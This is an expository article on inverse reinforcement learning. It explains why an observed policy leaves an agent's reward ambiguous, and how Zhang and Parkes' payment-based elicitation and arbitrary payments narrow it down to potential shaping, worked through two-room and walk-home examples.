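# Identifying an agent's reward by changing its incentives and observing its other policies

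## Why one observed policy does not reveal the reward

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is the problem of inferring what an agent, such as a person, animal or machine, wants from what it does. An observer watches the agent act, assumes that it acts well by its own standards, and looks for a reward function (a rule that scores each thing the agent might do) under which those actions make sense. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, formalised the problem and found that a large set of reward functions fits the same behaviour, which they called degeneracy. One way to narrow this set is to offer the agent incentives for certain actions, or change its surroundings, and rule out the reward functions that don't fit its new choices.

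Ng and Russell had two motives for inferring a reward instead of just copying the behaviour, according to *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a review of IRL and the economists' version of the problem. They wanted models of how people and animals learn, and rewards that would make a machine competent in some domain. A reward is often a much shorter description than the behaviour it produces. It should also remain useful when the environment changes, but only if the observer has found the right one. *A survey of inverse reinforcement learning* (Arora and Doshi, 2021) repeats Russell's point that a slight change in the environment, such as in how noisy its transitions are, can make a copied policy useless, while the reward still applies.

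### Two rooms

The usual model of sequential choice is the Markov decision process (MDP). It consists of states the agent can be in, actions it can take, transition probabilities (how likely each action is to lead from one state to another), a reward R(s, a) for taking action a in state s, and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. A reward n steps from now is multiplied by γⁿ. An environment is an MDP without its reward.

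An example environment has two rooms, A and B. In either room, the agent can stay or move to the other, and both actions always succeed. The discount factor is 0.5. The agent earns 1 each time it stays in B and 0 otherwise.

A policy is a rule that gives the agent's action, or its probabilities over actions, in each state. The value V(s) of a state is the total discounted reward the agent expects from s onward if it follows its policy. The Q-value Q(s, a) is the same total if the agent takes action a first and then follows its policy. An optimal policy picks an action with the highest Q-value in every state. Here an agent that stays in B forever collects 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + …, so V(B) = 2. From A, the best action is to move to B, which earns nothing now, so V(A) = 0.5 × 2 = 1. Staying in A for one more step, or leaving B, would be worth only 0.5 × 1 = 0.5. The agent therefore moves to B and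 stays there.

The observer now knows the rooms, the doors and the discount factor, but not the reward. The observer also sees the agent's policy, which is to move from A and stay in B, and knows how the agent turns a reward into choices. In practice, an observer usually sees only stretches of behaviour and has to estimate the policy from them. Not knowing how the agent makes choices adds further ambiguity. But the reward is ambiguous even with perfect data on a perfectly rational agent.

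### The condition that a reward has to meet

Ng and Russell worked with rewards that depend on the state alone, so that R is a column of numbers with one entry per state. For that case they found exactly which rewards make an observed policy π optimal. In the notation of Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, the condition is that, for every action a,

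(P_π − P_a)(I − γP_π)⁻¹ R ≥ 0,

where the inequality has to hold in every row, that is, in every state.

The formula reads from right to left. P_π is a table whose row for state s lists the probability of each next state when the agent follows its policy in s, and I is the identity matrix. The inverse (I − γP_π)⁻¹ equals the sum I + γP_π + γ²P_π² + …, which adds up the agent's expected visits to each state, with later visits discounted. Multiplying it by R gives the value of each state under the policy. P_a is the same kind of table for an agent that takes action a in every state. So P_π times the values is the expected value of the next state if the agent follows the policy, and P_a times the values is the expected value if it takes a once and then returns to the policy. The condition requires the first to be at least as large as the second in every state, so that no single deviation leads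 somewhere better. The reward of the current state drops out because the agent collects it whatever it does. Oh derives this step in the lecture slides *Inverse Reinforcement Learning* from the Bellman equation, which relates a state's value to the values of its successors. Checking single deviations is enough because a policy that no one-step deviation can improve is optimal.

In the two-room example, where R(A) and R(B) are the rewards for being in A and B, the inverse gives V(A) = R(A) + R(B) and V(B) = 2R(B). The condition for each action then simplifies to the same inequality, R(B) ≥ R(A). The agent's behaviour therefore shows only that it likes B at least as much as A.

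All rewards that pass the test form the consistent set, which recent work often calls the feasible set, as *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids* (2025) does. The observer knows every matrix in the formula, so each row is a linear inequality in the unknown numbers R, satisfied on one side of a flat boundary. The consistent set is the intersection of these half-spaces, so it is convex, meaning that any average of two consistent rewards is also consistent. Amin and Singh also assume that every reward lies between known bounds R_min and R_max, which makes the set a convex polytope, a bounded solid with flat faces. With bounds 0 and 1, the consistent set for the two rooms is a triangle with corners (R(A), R(B)) = (0, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1).

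The consistent set includes the corner (0, 0) because setting R = 0 turns every inequality in the condition into 0 ≥ 0. Every policy is optimal for an agent that is indifferent between all outcomes, so the zero reward is consistent with any observed policy, as long as the bounds allow it.

If rewards may depend on the action as well, the immediate payoff no longer cancels and the inequalities change, though they stay linear. The two rooms then have four unknown numbers, and the policy imposes two constraints on them:

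- R(A, stay) ≤ ½ [R(A, move) + R(B, stay)]
- R(B, move) ≤ 1½ R(B, stay) − ½ R(A, move)

Zero still passes, and there is far more room for rivals.

### Units, indifference and thin evidence

Some of the candidates in this set differ only in ways that never affect optimal behaviour. Amin and Singh call two rewards behaviourally equivalent if they produce the same optimal policies in every environment on the same states, whatever the actions, transitions and discount factor. They prove that adding the same constant to every state's reward, or multiplying all rewards by the same positive number, preserves this equivalence. The agent receives the constant whatever it does, and the multiplier only changes the units. For example, rewards of (1, 2, 3, 4) over four states are equivalent to rewards of (0, 1/3, 2/3, 1). For rewards on states these are the only equivalences, so subtracting the smallest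 entry and dividing by the range gives a standard form for each class.

Amin and Singh classify both this freedom of units and the all-constant reward as representational unidentifiability, which no choice of environments can remove. The constant reward needs separate treatment because an indifferent agent may do anything, including behave exactly like an agent with a real goal. A method that always recognised indifference would therefore misjudge some agents that do want something. Their definition of success leaves out the indifferent agent. An algorithm identifies the reward if it recovers any non-constant reward up to scale and an added constant, whatever it answers for an indifferent agent. Throughout this report, observations identify a reward "up to" some kind of change if the only candidates left differ from the true reward by changes of that kind.

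The other kind is experimental unidentifiability, where the candidate rewards would lead to different behaviour in some setting the observer has not yet seen. Amin and Singh illustrate it with a grid of squares and walls in which an agent always takes a shortest path to a square x. Perhaps only x is rewarding, or perhaps a second square y is also worth something, though less than x, and the agent passes through y whenever a shortest path to x allows it. Both rewards fit the observed policy, but they would lead to different behaviour if somebody moved the walls so that x was far away and y was close.

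In the two-room example, every reward in the triangle with R(B) > R(A) has the standard form (0, 1). Setting indifference aside, a single observation therefore identifies the state reward up to scale and an added constant. This happens because there are only two states and the reward cannot depend on the action. If it can depend on the action, rewards that differ by more than scale and a constant can explain the same policy.

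### The rival that likes going to B

Choose any function φ that assigns a number to each state, and change the reward for every step from s to s′ by φ(s) − γφ(s′). This is potential shaping. (Much of the literature writes γΦ(s′) − Φ(s), which is the same change with the sign of the function reversed.) Along any path through states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on, the discounted changes add up to

φ(s₀) − γφ(s₁) + γφ(s₁) − γ²φ(s₂) + … = φ(s₀).

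Every term cancels except the first, which depends only on the starting state, and the agent has no influence over that. Its total therefore changes by a fixed amount whatever it does, so its ranking of actions does not change. Adding a constant c to every reward is a special case, with φ equal to c/(1 − γ) in every state. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) introduced shaping in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*. They also proved a converse, that without further assumptions about the MDP, any change to the reward beyond shaping and positive scaling can lead to worse policies.

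Applying this to the two rooms with φ(A) = 0 and φ(B) = −2 gives a reward of 1 for leaving A, −2 for leaving B, and 0 for staying in either room.

| Room and action | Original reward | Q-value | Rival reward | Q-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, stay | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| A, move | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| B, stay | 1 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| B, move | 0 | 0.5 | −2 | −1.5 |

The original agent is rewarded for being in B. The rival agent is rewarded for moving to B but gets nothing once it is there, and it stays because leaving is penalized. Both agents move from A to B and then stay. Under either reward, moving is better than staying by 0.5 in A, and staying is better than moving by 1.5 in B.

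Shaping is not the only way to change the reward without changing the policy. For example, subtracting 100 from the original reward for leaving B leaves the policy the same, yet no shaping or rescaling turns one reward into the other. This is possible because an optimal policy reveals only which actions are best, not how much worse the others are. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2023) characterises all the rewards that fit the policy of an agent whose policy shows all of its optimal actions. The states can have any values, as long as the rewards of the optimal actions match those values exactly and the rewards of all other actions keep them worse.

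An observer who sees only part of the policy can infer even less about the reward. Suppose the agent starts in B and never leaves, so the observer never learns what it would do in A. Skalse and colleagues show that the observed behavior then puts almost no constraint on the rewards in unvisited states. It does rule out rewards in A high enough that the agent would have left B to get them.

### Noisy agents reveal more, up to a point

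An agent that makes mistakes in a known pattern reveals more about its reward than one that always acts optimally. A softmax agent takes action a in state s with probability proportional to exp(Q(s, a)/λ), where the temperature λ sets how noisy it is. The frequencies of its choices therefore reveal how much better one action is than another. With λ = 1 and the Q-values in the table, the agent would move out of A about 62% of the time and stay in B about 82% of the time. If the charge were 100, it would practically never leave B, so the observer could rule that candidate out. The observer can also infer the scale of the reward, because λ is known and doubling every reward makes the agent favor better actions more strongly.

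The rival survives. Its margins are the same, and so are its frequencies. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, prove that nothing in a single environment can get rid of it. They study a close relative of the agent just described, one that plans for its own randomness by maximising reward plus a bonus for keeping its choices varied. For any policy π of this kind, and for any function v of the state, the reward

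R(s, a) = λ log π(a|s) + v(s) − γE[v(s′)]

produces exactly that policy, with v as its value function (E is the average over the next state s′). There are no other candidates. The last two terms are potential shaping, so the policy identifies the reward up to shaping. A count of unknowns gives the same answer. With n states and k actions the reward has nk entries. The probabilities in each state sum to one, so the policy supplies n(k − 1) independent facts, and n numbers remain free. In the two rooms that leaves two out of four.

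More data from the same environment will not help, as *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) stresses, but assuming more about the reward does. According to the same note, a reward that depends on the state alone is identified up to an added constant exactly when every non-constant shaping would make it depend on the action. The two rooms meet this condition. In A, shaping changes the reward of staying by φ(A) − 0.5φ(A) and the reward of moving by φ(A) − 0.5φ(B), and these agree only if φ takes the same value in both rooms. An observer who is entitled to assume a state-only reward can therefore rule out the rival. That assumption may not hold for a real agent, since people sometimes enjoy going to places they do not much enjoy being in. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends the result to much more general state and action spaces, where the reward is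 still determined only up to shaping and may also vary on events that the agent's policy never brings about.

Setting v to zero and λ to one makes the reward equal to the logarithm of the observed policy. *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) points out that this reward explains the policy. Every state then has value zero, so the agent chooses actions only for their immediate reward. This reward restates the agent's behaviour and gives no information about its goals, but it fits the data as well as the true reward does.

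### When the wrong reward does harm

Skalse and colleagues point out that ambiguity about the reward is harmless whenever all remaining candidates lead to the same result in the intended use. For example, somebody who wants a second agent to walk to room B can use either reward in the table. Imitation may not require knowing the exact reward either. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* cites a 2004 result by Abbeel and Ng that, when rewards are weighted sums of known features, a learner can imitate an expert by accumulating the same amount of each feature, even though this does not determine the weights.

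An observer who infers the wrong reward can mispredict the agent once conditions change. Cao and colleagues connect this to the Lucas critique in economics, which warns that people's decision rules shift when policy shifts, so a model fitted to the old rules will mispredict the new ones. In the two-room example, suppose someone rewires room A so that "move" leaves the agent in A and "stay" carries it to B. The original agent wants to be in B, so it switches to "stay". The rival agent, if it is rewarded for the action itself, keeps choosing "move", collects 1 at every step, and never leaves A. An observer who had settled on the wrong candidate would have reproduced the old behaviour perfectly but predicted the opposite of what the agent does in the rewired room.

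The conclusion above depends on the rival's reward attaching to the action itself. If it attaches instead to the transition from A to B, whichever action causes it, the two rewards still differ by shaping after the rewiring, and both agents go to B. Shaping is then closer to a choice of units, at least while the discount factor stays the same. Letting rewards depend on the next state also allows more ambiguity, however. Skalse and colleagues prove that for any true reward there is another with the same expected payoff for every action in the first environment, and any chosen expected payoffs in the second for the actions whose transitions differ. They add that the result depends on this freedom.

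Amin and Singh measured how far off a reward inferred from a single observed policy can be. They simulated agents in mazes of 10 by 10 squares, where one square was worth 10, five were worth 1 and the rest were worth nothing, with a discount factor of 0.8. They chose one reward from the consistent set using Ng and Russell's rule of thumb, which favours rewards that make the observed actions beat the alternatives by a wide margin and that have few non-zero entries. They tried 100 random mazes and a range of settings. Even in the best case, the largest error on any square averaged more than 5, over half the value of the most rewarding square. The agents were perfectly rational and the observer saw their whole policy, so neither noise nor missing data caused the error.

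A better rule for choosing among the candidate rewards would not help, because the observed behaviour fits them all equally well. The observer has to change something and watch again, for example by adding known rewards for particular actions or by changing where actions lead. The remaining questions are which of these experiments would distinguish the agent that likes being in B from the agent that likes going there, and how far an experimenter can narrow the set of consistent rewards.

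## How payments and missed targets rule out candidate rewards

An experimenter can learn about an agent's reward by paying it to behave differently and watching what it does. Zhang and Parkes (2008) gave an algorithm for this in *Enabling Environment Design via Active Indirect Elicitation*. The method is active because the experimenter creates new evidence, and indirect because the experimenter doesn't ask the agent what it wants. Zhang and Parkes doubted that asking would work, because an agent would struggle to put a number on each state when the states depend on one another, or to compare whole policies it has never considered.

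The algorithm was designed for policy teaching, which means using payments to get an agent to follow a chosen policy, called the target policy. For example, a teacher may want a student to study in a certain way, or a website owner may want users to contribute content. Learning the agent's reward was only a means to this end, which affects when the algorithm stops.

Policy teaching needs more information about the reward than imitation does, because the payment must be large enough to outweigh the reward the agent already has. Zhang and Parkes give the example of a car buyer who will not change their mind over a five-dollar discount.

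### One round at a time

The experimenter starts with the agent's ordinary policy and the consistent set, which contains every reward that meets Ng and Russell's condition for that policy. Each round then has four steps:

1. Guess a reward R̂ from the consistent set.
2. Compute a payment Δ for each state such that an agent with reward R̂ + Δ would strictly prefer the target policy to any other.
3. Offer the agent these payments and observe its new policy π′.
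4. If π′ is the target, stop. Otherwise, add a new condition to the consistent set and guess again.

The new condition is the same as the old one, except that it applies to the reward the agent was responding to, which is its own reward plus the payment. For every action a,

(P_π′ − P_a)(I − γP_π′)⁻¹ (R + Δ) ≥ 0.

The experimenter knows Δ, having chosen it, so R is still the only unknown and the inequalities are still linear. The consistent set therefore stays convex as it shrinks.

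Step 2 is easy to compute. If the experimenter knew the reward, they could find the cheapest payment that induces the target by solving a linear program, an optimisation problem whose objective and constraints are all linear. When the reward is unknown, Zhang and Parkes accept any permitted payment that would induce the target if the guessed reward were correct, even if it is not the cheapest.

In the two-room example, suppose the reward depends only on the room and is 0 in A and 1 in B. The experimenter knows that both rewards lie between 0 and 2, and has seen the agent move to B and stay there, so R(B) ≥ R(A). The target policy is to move to A and stay there. A payment for each step spent in A will produce this policy if it exceeds R(B) − R(A), whose true value is 1.

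The consistent set is a triangle, and the experimenter guesses its centre, where R(A) is about 0.67 and R(B) about 1.33. The gap under this guess is 0.67, so a payment of 0.7 should be enough to move the agent to A. The agent still goes to B when offered 0.7, so R(B) ≥ R(A) + 0.7, which rules out the guess along with 58% of the triangle. The centre of what remains is about (0.43, 1.57), with a gap of 1.13, so the experimenter now offers 1.2. The second guess is also wrong, but this payment is large enough that the agent moves to A and stays there, and the algorithm stops.

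### What a miss proves

If a rational agent follows any policy other than the target, its reward cannot be R̂, because the experimenter chose the payment Δ so that the target would be the only optimal policy for an agent with reward R̂ + Δ. This inference is why step 2 requires a strict preference, which Zhang and Parkes enforce by making the target beat every alternative by at least a small margin ε in every state. Without this margin, another policy could tie with the target, and an agent whose reward is R̂ might follow that policy instead.

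When the agent follows the target as the guess predicted, the guess remains consistent, but this result can still rule out other rewards. In the two-room example, the agent moves to A for a payment of 1.2, so the gap is at most 1.2, which rules out every reward with a larger gap.

A missed target also provides more information than that the payment failed. Each observed policy yields an inequality for every state and every alternative action, so an environment with 16 states and 5 actions yields up to 64 inequalities per round. Zhang and Parkes point out that an answer to a direct question typically yields one.

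Suppose a child can walk home from school by a road or through a park. The road leads straight home, but in the park he can stay or go home. He gets r for the road, p for each step he spends in the park and h once for arriving home, and his discount factor is 0.5. Without payments, he goes to the park and stays there. Staying forever is worth 2p, so his choice to stay shows that h ≤ 2p.

His parents want him to take the road, and offer him 0.3 for doing so and 1.5 for arriving home. He responds by walking home through the park. This is not the target, but it shows two things:

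- He left the park, so h + 1.5 ≥ 2p.
- He preferred the park to the road, so p ≥ r + 0.3.

The first inequality and h ≤ 2p together limit his reward for getting home to a range of width 1.5. The second shows that the parents have to pay more for the road, and that a larger payment for arriving home would not help, because he gets that payment on either route. If he had stayed in the park, they would have learned that h + 1.5 ≤ 2p and ruled out a different set of rewards.

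### What the method assumes

Zhang and Parkes list seven assumptions:

1. There are finitely many states and actions.
2. The reward in each state lies between −Rmax and Rmax, for some known number Rmax.
3. The agent can work out its optimal policy.
4. The experimenter observes that policy.
5. The agent adds payments to its own reward, so that it plans for R + Δ.
6. The agent's own reward stays the same from round to round.
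7. The agent responds to the current payments without considering how its behaviour will affect future ones.

Their model also makes the reward depend only on the state, so it excludes the rival agent that likes going to B. They note that the method extends easily to rewards and payments for actions.

Zhang and Parkes say that the third, sixth and seventh assumptions are hard to satisfy, but that mild violations should not cause major problems. They do not test this claim, and there is some reason for caution because the algorithm never withdraws a condition. If the agent makes a mistake in one state, the resulting inequality can permanently exclude its true reward. When the mistake is small, the true reward is only just outside the consistent set. An experimenter could allow for such mistakes by loosening every inequality slightly, but each round would then rule out less.

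The fourth assumption is easier to relax. An experimenter who sees only samples of the agent's behaviour can use them to estimate the inequalities. Zhang, Parkes and Chen (2009), in *Policy Teaching Through Reward Function Learning*, extended the method to partial observations and to targets that specify only part of a policy. The seventh assumption fails if the agent can benefit from holding out for a better offer. A later section covers the problems this raises.

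Zhang and Parkes also allow no negative payments and cap the expected discounted total the agent would collect by following the target from its starting state. For example, paying 1.2 per step in room A costs 2.4 in total if the agent starts there and stays. With a budget of 1.6, the experimenter could offer at most 0.8 per step, which is too little to attract an agent whose gap is 1. The algorithm would eventually report failure, and the experimenter would know only that the gap is roughly 0.8 or more.

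The ban on negative payments restricts the experimenter less than the budget does. Paying the agent the same amount in every state except one has the same effect on its choices as fining it that amount in the one state, but costs more.

Some targets cannot be reached with any budget. For example, if rewards and payments depend only on the state, no payment can make the agent strictly prefer to stay in whichever of two rooms it is in, because each room would have to be better than the other. The experimenter can avoid this problem by paying for the actions that the target prescribes.

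### Why the search ends

A miss rules out the guess and also every reward close to it. Suppose that, under the guess plus the payment, the target action beats every alternative by at least ε in Q-value. Changing the reward in every state by less than some amount δ changes the value of any policy by less than δ/(1 − γ). This value enters the Q-value one step later, multiplied by γ, so the difference between two Q-values changes by less than 2γδ/(1 − γ). That is too little to overturn a margin of ε if

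δ = ε(1 − γ)/(2γ).

Every reward that differs from the guess by less than δ in each state would therefore also have led the agent to follow the target. If the agent doesn't follow it, the experimenter can rule out all of these rewards. They fill a hypercube centred on the guess, with one dimension per state and sides of length 2δ.

Each miss rules out a hypercube of candidate rewards, and no later guess can fall inside it. All rewards lie between −Rmax and Rmax, so the algorithm must end after finitely many guesses. It either finds a payment that induces the target or reports that no permitted payment does so by the required margin. This holds however the experimenter chooses the guesses, but the guarantee by itself is weak because the number of hypercubes grows exponentially with the number of states.

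Zhang and Parkes propose guessing the centroid (centre of mass) of the remaining set, which gives a much stronger guarantee. They rely on Grünbaum's 1960 result that if a flat cut divides a convex body in two, the part containing the centroid has at least 1/e of the volume, or about 37%. After a miss, the new consistent set is convex and no longer contains the centroid, so a flat boundary can separate the two. The miss rules out everything on the centroid's side of this boundary, which is at least 1/e of the volume. In the two-room example, the first miss removed 58%.

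To turn this into a number of rounds, compare the largest possible set with the smallest relevant one. The set starts inside a box with sides of length 2Rmax, and the small hypercube has sides of length 2δ, so the box has (Rmax/δ)^|S| times the volume, where |S| is the number of states. Each miss divides the remaining volume by at least b = 1/(1 − 1/e), or about 1.58. The number of rounds is then at most

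|S| log_b(Rmax/δ).

With 16 states, Rmax = 4, ε = 0.01 and γ = 0.7, δ is about 0.0021 and Rmax/δ is about 1,867. The bound is 16 × 16.4, or about 263 rounds. Counting hypercubes over the same range of rewards would give a bound of more than 10⁵² rounds. The bound of 263 grows in proportion to the number of states but only slowly with the required precision, so making ε ten times smaller adds about 80 rounds.

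This argument assumes that the set of candidate rewards cannot shrink below the size of one small hypercube while the search continues. That could fail if the true reward lies at the edge of the set, where some of its neighbours have already been ruled out. Zhang, Chen and Parkes, in *A General Approach to Environment Design with One Agent*, address this by shifting the boundary of each cut back until it almost touches the refuted guess. The cut still removes the guess but leaves a whole hypercube around the true reward. If the set becomes smaller than that hypercube without success, the experimenter can conclude that the goal is unattainable. However, the guarantee covers only goals that the agent would still fulfil if its reward were somewhat different.

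Computing the exact centroid is intractable in large problems. Zhang and Parkes show that averaging a modest number of random points from the set works almost as well and keeps the logarithmic bound with high probability. But the computing time for each guess grows with the sixth power of the number of states, and they doubt the method would scale to large environments.

### A faster way to guess

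The two-sided slack heuristic is a practical way to choose the guess and the payment together, and it needs only a linear program. The slack in an inequality is how far it is from failing. A guess with a lot of slack in the conditions from past observations lies deep inside the consistent set. A payment that gives the target a lot of slack would still work if the guess were somewhat wrong, so a miss rules out a large region around the guess. The heuristic makes the smallest slack on either side as large as possible.

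Multiplying all rewards and payments by ten would multiply the slack by ten without making the experiment more informative. The heuristic therefore subtracts a penalty proportional to the total size of the guessed rewards. In round t, the linear program has about 2t|S||A| constraints, where |A| is the number of actions. With 16 states and 5 actions, the fifth round has about 800, which standard software handles easily. The heuristic's only guarantee on the number of rounds is the weak one that applies to every way of guessing.

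Zhang and Parkes tested the method on a simulated advertising network, in which an advertiser pays a publisher to arrange the links on a website in a particular way. The method took around 10 rounds on average for environments with up to 100 states. Zhang, Parkes and Chen also report that heuristics of this kind were effective in a simulated advertising network.

### The child walking home

The most detailed experiment, in *Value-Based Policy Teaching with Active Indirect Elicitation* (Zhang and Parkes, 2008), concerns a harder problem. The experimenter has a reward of their own rather than a single target policy, and wants whichever of the agent's possible policies is worth most to them within the budget. This problem is NP-hard even when the agent's reward is known, so there is no known efficient method for solving it in general. The proof shows that it includes the knapsack problem, which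 is to pack the most valuable set of items without exceeding a weight limit.

In this version, if the agent does what the guess predicted (a hit), the experimenter records the payment as the best so far, adds the corresponding condition to the consistent set and keeps going. The experimenter then considers only rewards for which some permitted payment would do better than the current best by at least a small amount κ. The search ends when no such reward is left.

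The experiments simulated a child who leaves school, walks to a park and stays there, while his parents want him home, preferably without a stop at the park. He could walk in any compass direction on a grid or stay put. In two of the three types of environment, his reward was drawn at random from 0.5 to 1.5 for the park and from 1 to 2 for home. The road squares either all had the same reward or each had a random one. In the third type, every square had a random reward. The budget was set so that the parents could usually get him to come home after visiting the park, but could rarely get him to skip it. The discount factor was 0.7, and both ε and κ were 0.01.

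The researchers compared four ways of choosing the guess and the payment. The guess was either the reward with the most slack or the one expected to give the parents the most value. For each type of guess, they either chose the payment that gave the intended policy the most slack or skipped this step. They averaged each result over 10 simulated environments and stopped any search that reached 50 rounds.

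Maximising slack on both sides worked best, averaging under 7 rounds at every size up to 16 states. Choosing the most promising reward and then maximising the payment's slack also worked well. Pursuing value alone did poorly in smaller environments, where it often failed to find a good policy or to rule out much early on. In larger environments, all four methods averaged under 15 rounds.

Computation was a bigger obstacle than the number of rounds. Finding the best payment for a known reward took about 20 seconds with 16 states and 4 to 7 minutes with 20 states, on a desktop computer of the time. The running time appeared to grow exponentially.

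The bound of 263 rounds calculated above and this experiment's average of under 7 use the same values of γ, ε and Rmax, but they apply to different algorithms, so comparing them does not show how loose the bound is. The bound applies when the experimenter has a single target and always guesses the centroid. The experiment had no single target and used other ways of guessing, and Zhang, Chen and Parkes note that this version had only the weaker guarantee, which is linear in the number of hypercubes. The advertising simulation is a closer match because it did have a single target. All of these agents were simulated planners that satisfied the assumptions by construction, so the results are weak evidence of how many rounds a real person would require.

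### When the reward itself is the goal

Policy teaching can succeed while leaving most of the agent's reward unknown. In the two-room example, the algorithm stopped after the second payment because the agent had moved to A. Even if the experimenter counts that move as evidence, every reward with a gap between 0.7 and 1.2 still fits the observations. These rewards cover about a quarter of the original triangle and include both the true reward (0, 1) and the mistaken guess (0.43, 1.57).

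An experimenter who wants to identify the reward has to continue after a payment produces the target policy, and keep the condition this result places on the reward. The original algorithm guesses only rewards for which a permitted payment would produce the target. This is sensible in policy teaching, since there is no point in preparing for an agent that no permitted payment could persuade. But the algorithm has not refuted the other rewards, and one of them may be the true one, so the experimenter also has to keep them in the consistent set until an observation rules them out.

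The experimenter also has to choose payments differently. A payment that is very likely to succeed is good for teaching but often reveals little. If the budget allowed 2 per step in room A, an experimenter following the two-sided slack heuristic would offer the full 2 in the first round, because that gives the target the most slack. The agent would move to A, which would show only that the gap is at most 2, and the experimenter already knew that from the limits on the reward. To find the gap, the experimenter should offer an amount that the agent would accept under some of the remaining candidate rewards and refuse under others. Starting from a range of 0.7 to 1.2, the next offer could be 0.95, which the agent would refuse, and the one after that about 1.08, which it would accept. Each offer halves the range, so six offers are enough to determine the gap to within 0.01.

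In larger environments, the experimenter would also have to vary the target, because a single target tests only some of the comparisons between states. In the walk-home example, raising the payment for arriving home can show how the child compares home with the park, but not how much he prefers the park to the road. To learn that, the parents have to change what they pay for one of the two routes.

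The experimenter needs a different rule for when to stop, because the volume of the consistent set is a poor measure of how much is still unknown. A set can have almost no volume and still be long in one direction. After the experimenter measures the gap between the two rooms' rewards, the remaining candidates form a thin strip from (0, 1) to (1, 2). Further payments would make the strip thinner but no shorter, because the rewards along its length differ only by an added constant.

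## What payments alone can and cannot reveal

In a fixed environment, an experimenter who can offer an agent any payments, for as long as they like, can distinguish any two rewards except those that differ by potential shaping. The agent that likes being in room B and the agent that likes going there therefore respond identically to every offer.

This limit applies when the agent always acts optimally, the transitions and discount factor stay the same, and the experimenter sees the agent's whole policy after each offer. The agent's reward R(s, a) and the payment Δ(s, a) can both depend on the state and the action, and the payment can be negative.

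### Why shaping survives every payment

Suppose that R′ is a shaping of R, so that

R′(s, a) = R(s, a) + φ(s) − γE[φ(s′)],

where E is the average over the next state s′. If the experimenter adds the same Δ to both rewards, the difference between them is still φ(s) − γE[φ(s′)]. So R′ + Δ is a shaping of R + Δ and has the same optimal policies. This is true of every payment, so no series of payments can separate the two.

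In the two-room example, the original agent earns 1 for each step it stays in B. The rival earns 1 for leaving A and loses 2 for leaving B. Suppose the experimenter pays x for each step the agent stays in A. Staying there forever is then worth 2x to either agent. Going to B and staying there is worth 1 to either agent, though the original earns it by staying in B and the rival earns it by leaving A. Both agents therefore switch to staying in A once x exceeds 0.5. If they start in B, both leave for A once x exceeds 2.

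### A payment that separates any other pair

If two rewards R and R′ do not differ by shaping, the experimenter can always separate them by offering

Δ = −(R + R′)/2.

An agent with reward R then plans for (R − R′)/2, and an agent with reward R′ plans for (R′ − R)/2. Each is the negative of the other, so the best policy for one agent is the worst for the other.

Could the two agents still follow the same policy? Write D for the difference R′ − R. A policy that is optimal for both would have to give the highest possible total of D from every state, and also the lowest. Every policy would then give the same total from a given state s, which we can call W(s). In particular, taking any action a in s must lead to this total, so

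W(s) = D(s, a) + γE[W(s′)].

Rearranging gives D(s, a) = W(s) − γE[W(s′)], which is a shaping with φ = W. But R and R′ do not differ by shaping, so no policy is optimal for both agents. Whatever the agent does in response to this payment, the experimenter can rule out at least one of the two rewards.

For example, a second agent could be like the original except that it loses 100 whenever it leaves B. The two agents follow the same policy when nobody pays them. The formula gives a payment of −1 for staying in B and 50 for leaving it. With these payments, the original agent gains 50 each time it leaves B, so it goes back and forth between the rooms. The second agent would lose 50 each time, so it never leaves.

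The experimenter can avoid the fine of 1 by adding 1 to every payment. The payments are then 0 for staying in B, 51 for leaving B and 1 for either action in A. Adding a large enough constant makes any set of payments non-negative in the same way.

If the experimenter has a list of N candidates, no two of which differ only by shaping, at most N − 1 of these payments are needed, because each one eliminates at least one candidate. If the reward could be any set of numbers, a finite number of payments can narrow the range but cannot determine the reward exactly, because each offer has only finitely many possible responses. Payments therefore identify the reward up to shaping in the sense that, for any two rewards that differ by more than shaping, some payment would separate them.

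### Finding the reward from the switching points

The experimenter can also find the reward without starting from a pair of candidates. Suppose they pay x for a single action a in a single state s, which the agent would not otherwise choose there. While the agent keeps to its old policy, it never collects this payment, so its old values still apply. Taking the action once and then returning to the old policy is worth Q(s, a) + x. The old policy therefore stays optimal until x exceeds the margin

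m(s, a) = V(s) − Q(s, a),

which is how much the agent would lose by taking that action once.

Since Q(s, a) is the immediate reward plus γE[V(s′)], the reward is

R(s, a) = −m(s, a) + V(s) − γE[V(s′)].

The last two terms are a shaping, so the margins determine the reward up to shaping. In the two-room example, the margins are 0.5 for staying in A, 1.5 for leaving B, and 0 for the two actions the agent prefers. A reward of −0.5 for staying in A, −1.5 for leaving B, and 0 otherwise is therefore equivalent, up to shaping, to both the original reward and the rival.

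With n states and k actions, there are n(k − 1) margins to measure. Measuring them leaves the n values V(s) unknown, because the agent always chooses by comparing the actions in its current state, and V(s) is the same for all of them.

### Scale and indifference

Unlike a change of environment, a payment can reveal the scale of the reward. If R′ is c times R, with c ≠ 1, the two differ by (c − 1)R. This is a shaping only if R is a shaping of the zero reward, in which case the agent is indifferent between all policies. For any other agent, the experimenter can distinguish R from every other multiple of it. In the two-room example, an agent whose rewards are ten times as large follows the same policy without payment but switches to staying in A at x = 5 instead of 0.5.

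Payments also reveal whether an agent is indifferent. An indifferent agent's margins are all zero, so it follows any payment, however small, while an agent with a real goal does not follow every small payment. In Amin and Singh's setting, no choice of environments could reveal either the reward's scale or indifference. Payments reveal both because they add a known amount to the reward, which gives the experimenter a unit for measuring it. Payments cannot reveal a constant added to the reward, since adding a constant is a form of shaping.

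Payments measure an agent's reward only in units of the payment. If one unit of payment is worth two units of reward to the agent, but the experimenter assumes it is worth one, the agent will switch policies at half the expected payment, and the experimenter will infer rewards half as large as they are. The inferred reward will still correctly predict how the agent responds to further payments of the same kind. But it can't show whether one agent cares more about an outcome than another agent does, because the same payment may be worth more to one of them.

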